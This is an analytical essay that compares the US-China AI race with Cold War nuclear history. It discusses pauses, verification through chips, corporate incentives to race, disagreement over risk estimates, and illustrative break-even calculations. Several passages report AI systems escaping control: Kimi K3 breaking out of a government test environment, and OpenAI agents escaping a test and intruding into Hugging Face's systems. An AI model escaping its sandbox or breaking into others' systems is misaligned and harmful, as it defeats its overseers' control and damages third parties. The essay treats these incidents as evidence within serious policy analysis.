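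Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show Beijing that it is serious about a deal. If China insists on racing, they would have the United States resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. This is close to Osgood's approach of moving first and watching the response, though a full pause would be a much larger first step than any he proposed. They think the pause is necessary because they expect the safety work to take many years, far more time than the American lead could provide.

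## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, replies that people can learn from the differences. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of the analyses she read warned that software would be much harder to monitor than uranium. Several authors therefore proposed monitoring something physical, advanced chips.

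The Cold War comparison is useful for designing institutions, because a government can copy the useful parts and drop the rest. It is less helpful for deciding how much risk to accept, because some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour restraint and others favour staying ahead.

### Disaster without a war

A nuclear bomb does little harm unless someone uses it. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause a disaster in the country that built it, even in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues think this danger distinguishes the AI race from earlier arms races. A country that speeds up its AI work adds to its own risk even if its rival does nothing, and it cannot deter a loss of control by threatening to retaliate.

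This mostly favours restraint and also gives each government a reason to want the other's AI to be safe. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an essay from Tsinghua University, calls safety one of the few areas left where the two countries can work together. But a study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, found that countries needed a great deal of trust to share the more complex kinds of nuclear safety technology, because explaining them could reveal secrets. General methods for controlling AI may therefore be easier to share than details of how a company protects a particular model.

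The same difference is also an argument for staying ahead. A careless Chinese AI project might destroy the United States, which a careless Soviet bomb factory could not have done. A country therefore has a reason to develop the technology first if it is more careful than its rival. American officials have given some reason to doubt that the United States is. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

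### Is there an alternative like deterrence?

Deterrence let the West avoid both war and surrender, because each side could keep its weapons for decades without using them. Superintelligence has no obvious equivalent, since a country risks losing control of it as soon as it is built, and only threatening to build it provides little protection. Possible substitutes include the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose and an agreement to slow down.

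Perhaps nobody needs such a device, because no lead would last long enough to be decisive. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But competitors now knew that the approach worked and where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the best chips, but those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

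They also doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because returns in most technologies diminish. This is their weakest point, because AI is already speeding up its own development, and if progress is fast enough, a rival four months behind may be too late. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a different reason for doubt in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists. He says people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear forces.

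If Sheehan is right, a Chinese lead in AI would be more like the first Soviet bomb than a conquest. The United States would be less safe but could still defend itself, and would have much less reason to risk losing control of AI to stay ahead. If he is wrong, AI is a harder problem than the bomb was, because one side could win without the other being able to stop it.

### Tyranny under either winner

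Russell hoped that a world tyranny would eventually end, and the Soviet collapse gave that hope some support. The hope fails if Aschenbrenner is right that robot soldiers and police could keep a dictator in power permanently. A permanent Chinese tyranny over the world would be far worse than one that lasted a century, so this possibility is a reason to stay ahead of China.

An American victory is less attractive in the AI case because an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Winning the Cold War carried no such danger. Elections and courts are good reasons to think tyranny is less likely if the United States wins than if China does. But they depend on people carrying out court orders and refusing the president's illegal ones, and a president with an obedient superintelligence might need very few people's cooperation.

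The argument for staying ahead therefore depends on how much less likely a lasting tyranny is under Washington than under Beijing. If the chances were 10% under Washington and 60% under Beijing, it would matter a great deal who won. If they were 40% and 60%, it would matter less than half as much, and avoiding a single winner would be more important.

### Slowing down by degrees

A country that has destroyed all its bombs is exposed to blackmail until it can build more. Slowing AI development is easier to do in small steps than disarming is. A government could delay the largest training runs by a few weeks, watch what its rival did, and then continue or stop. Osgood had to look for steps that gave up enough to be convincing but were still safe, and AI probably offers more of them than nuclear weapons did.

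Nuclear disarmament saves money, but slowing down AI may delay new medicines and economic growth, because AI is useful for more than fighting. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths that AI could have prevented. If losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced that risk by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. The benefits of faster progress are therefore a strong argument against a delay only if the delay would make AI almost no safer.

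Arbel and Tokson want the government to compare costs and benefits, as it does for medicines and cars, instead of treating any loss of speed as a defeat.

The benefits of a technology also make it harder to stop later. Rendall (2026) explains how states came to depend on the bomb in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

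Rendall's other explanation is that people widely believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. Each generation gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. If the annual probability of nuclear war were 0.5%, a president would face a 2% risk over a four-year term, while the world would face a 39% risk over a century. Each president in turn would have little reason to give up the weapons. Rendall adds in a forum post about the research, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that many Americans and Russians told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

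Rendall goes too far when he says that nuclear weapons will certainly be used sooner or later. If the annual risk started at 0.5% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 10%. His explanation of why governments leave the problem to their successors does not depend on that claim.

Rendall thinks that AI may follow the same pattern. He suspects that keeping AI under control will be a long and untidy task that people could fail at any stage, whereas many people see superintelligence as a danger that humanity has to get through only once to be safe. He quotes an image from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. If this is roughly right, governments should set limits early, before whole economies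 depend on the next advance in AI.

### Whether China is racing

After 1949, American analysts argued about how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had and what it would do with them, but nobody doubted that it was building them. With AI, observers dispute whether China is trying to build superintelligence at all.

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "race" for two different contests. Beall (2025), testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, distinguished a race for economic, military and political advantage from a race to superintelligence. China is certainly in the first, but it doesn't follow that it is in the second.

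Chinese policy suggests the government mainly wants people to use AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that Beijing aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030 and that its leaders worry most about AI turning people against the regime. Sheehan says President Xi Jinping expects AI to help a huge number of industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the companies' different priorities partly to this policy and partly to constraints on the industry.

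Chinese researchers also tend to expect a slower route to human-level AI. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they think it will come from robots learning from the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself very quickly. She suggests that each side's view reflects its resources, since China is short of advanced chips and strong in manufacturing.

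Beijing has also treated loss of control as a real possibility for at least two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator first included loss of control in a safety framework in September 2024, and added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence a year later. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a newer framework includes a warning that AI may speed up its own progress. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

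The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to building AI as capable as people in every field, according to a leaked transcript of the meeting. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about this goal, and about AI that improves itself, than most observers believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American companies' safety work. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Xiaomi's head of AI development told officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend. The company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely.

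jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits most of the evidence. Leading companies want AI that improves itself, while the government has concentrated on using AI and keeping it under control, and has not shown that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The *Qiushi* article is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears, because it did not call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's view. Soviet leaders also praised disarmament while they built missiles.

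The distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence may not last either, because a company that builds a self-improving system could end up with superintelligence without aiming for it. Chinese models, like American ones, can already evade controls. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a restricted environment where the British government's AI Security Institute was testing it.

Even so, the uncertainty makes the case for restraint stronger than it was in the Cold War, because a slowdown would harm the United States less if China were not racing. China is also behind, by about half a year according to VandeHei, so a delay of a few weeks would not give it the lead. American talk of a race could itself change Beijing's aims. Thompson describes a common argument that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. He has often heard it from people who begin by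 saying that they are not experts on China.

### Companies with something to gain

Governments decided how many nuclear weapons to build, even when private contractors made the parts. Private companies lead AI development, and many of them benefit when politicians believe there is a race. Arbel and Tokson give the example of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements for the ban made the same argument.

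Some participants in the Cold War debate also had a stake in its outcome. The US Air Force, for example, wanted more missiles and greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union would soon have. AI companies' claims about China need the same checking as the Air Force's forecasts did.

Because private companies develop AI, some of the pressure to race comes from competition within the United States. If China stopped all its AI research, American companies would still compete with each other, and some would still cut corners on safety. Part of the risk that people blame on the rivalry with China would remain even if the United States won. Washington could reduce this part by law without Beijing's agreement, which makes the task easier in one respect than limiting missiles was. But Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests with an order, while a president who wants to slow AI has to regulate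 companies that can sue and lobby.

### What inspectors could count

From the 1960s, American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, so the two governments could agree to limit them. An AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A side that is unsure of its rival's strength may overestimate it, as Americans did over the missile gap.

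Hatz summarises two studies that are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker compared possible AI treaties with nuclear ones and concluded that governments could reduce the problem to a level they had handled before, if they focused on chips and started developing inspection methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. They accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases a trained model, others can use it without having to train their own.

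Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably make it possible in the long run to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might then work for some years before gradually failing.

A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should remain involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, the short Chinese record of the meeting adds little.

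On the whole, the difficulty of verification favours staying ahead, but how strongly depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. The Soviet Union gained some test data by secretly preparing to end the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and the United States caught up quickly. A secret project to build superintelligence could harm the other side far more, but only if a lead of several months proved decisive.

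### How well anyone knows the risk

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War are uncertain, but they draw on decades of crises and false alarms. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so estimates of its risk have no such record to draw on. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Rendall and colleagues cite the same survey's finding that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

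Forecasters disagree more about AI than about nuclear war. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 2%. For nuclear war, experts' estimate was only twice that of superforecasters.

AI has progressed much faster than the superforecasters expected. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This is a reason to trust their low estimate of the risk of catastrophe less, but the high estimates could still be wrong, because very capable AI could prove easy to control.

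Recent incidents provide some evidence about whether people can control AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Kimi K3 escaped a month later. Like the false alarms at NORAD, these incidents show that the early stages of a disaster do happen. They provide much less evidence about the later stages, in which AI would have to defeat every attempt to stop it.

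A wide range of estimates does not justify treating the risk as small. Someone who thinks a 1% risk and a 20% risk are equally plausible should act as if the risk were 10.5%.

### An AI break-even ratio

Suppose that the United States can either race or slow down alone. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Race | Slow down alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China builds superintelligence first | 10% | 40% |
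| Chance that whoever builds it first loses control | 15% | 10% |

Suppose also that if China builds it first and keeps control, there is a 50% chance that it gains the power to dominate the world and uses it. The risk of Chinese domination is 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.5, or 4.25%, if America races, and 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.5, or 18%, if it slows down. Racing lowers the risk of domination by 13.75 percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by 5 points, so the break-even ratio is 2.75. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

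| Change | Domination risk removed by racing | Loss-of-control risk added | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 points | 5 points | 2.75 |
| Loss of control is a tenth as likely | 14.9 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Loss of control is three times as likely | 11.25 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Superintelligence gives China only a 10% chance of domination | 2.75 | 5 | 0.55 |
| China is not racing, and its chance of being first is 5% or 15% | 4.6 | 5 | 0.9 |
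| An American winner has a tenth of China's chance of becoming a world tyrant | 12.6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The benefits lost by slowing count as much as 2 points of domination risk | 15.75 | 5 | 3.15 |
| Both countries slow down under an agreement, and the risk of losing control falls to 5% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

The ratio leaves out how long Chinese domination would last, which determines how many times worse extinction is. Suppose, as in the comparison for the 1980s, that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years and that life under domination is worth half as much as normal life. If losing control kills everyone, it is 100 times as bad as 200 years of domination but only twice as bad as permanent domination. At the first ratio, 2.75, racing is better only if the chance that Chinese rule would be permanent, rather than last 200 years, is above about 72%. If loss of control is a tenth as likely,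 that threshold falls to about 5%. In the four rows with a ratio below 2, racing is worse even if Chinese rule would certainly be permanent.

An agreement that both countries keep changes the result most, because it removes nearly all the benefit of racing and doubles the danger that racing adds. Even if there were a one-in-five chance that China cheated and left the United States no better off than if it had slowed down alone, the ratio would rise only to about 0.35. Racing would then be the better choice only for someone who thought Chinese domination almost three times as bad as losing control of AI. Among the questions of fact, the likelihood of losing control matters most, since plausible estimates of it move the ratio from 0.75 to 30.
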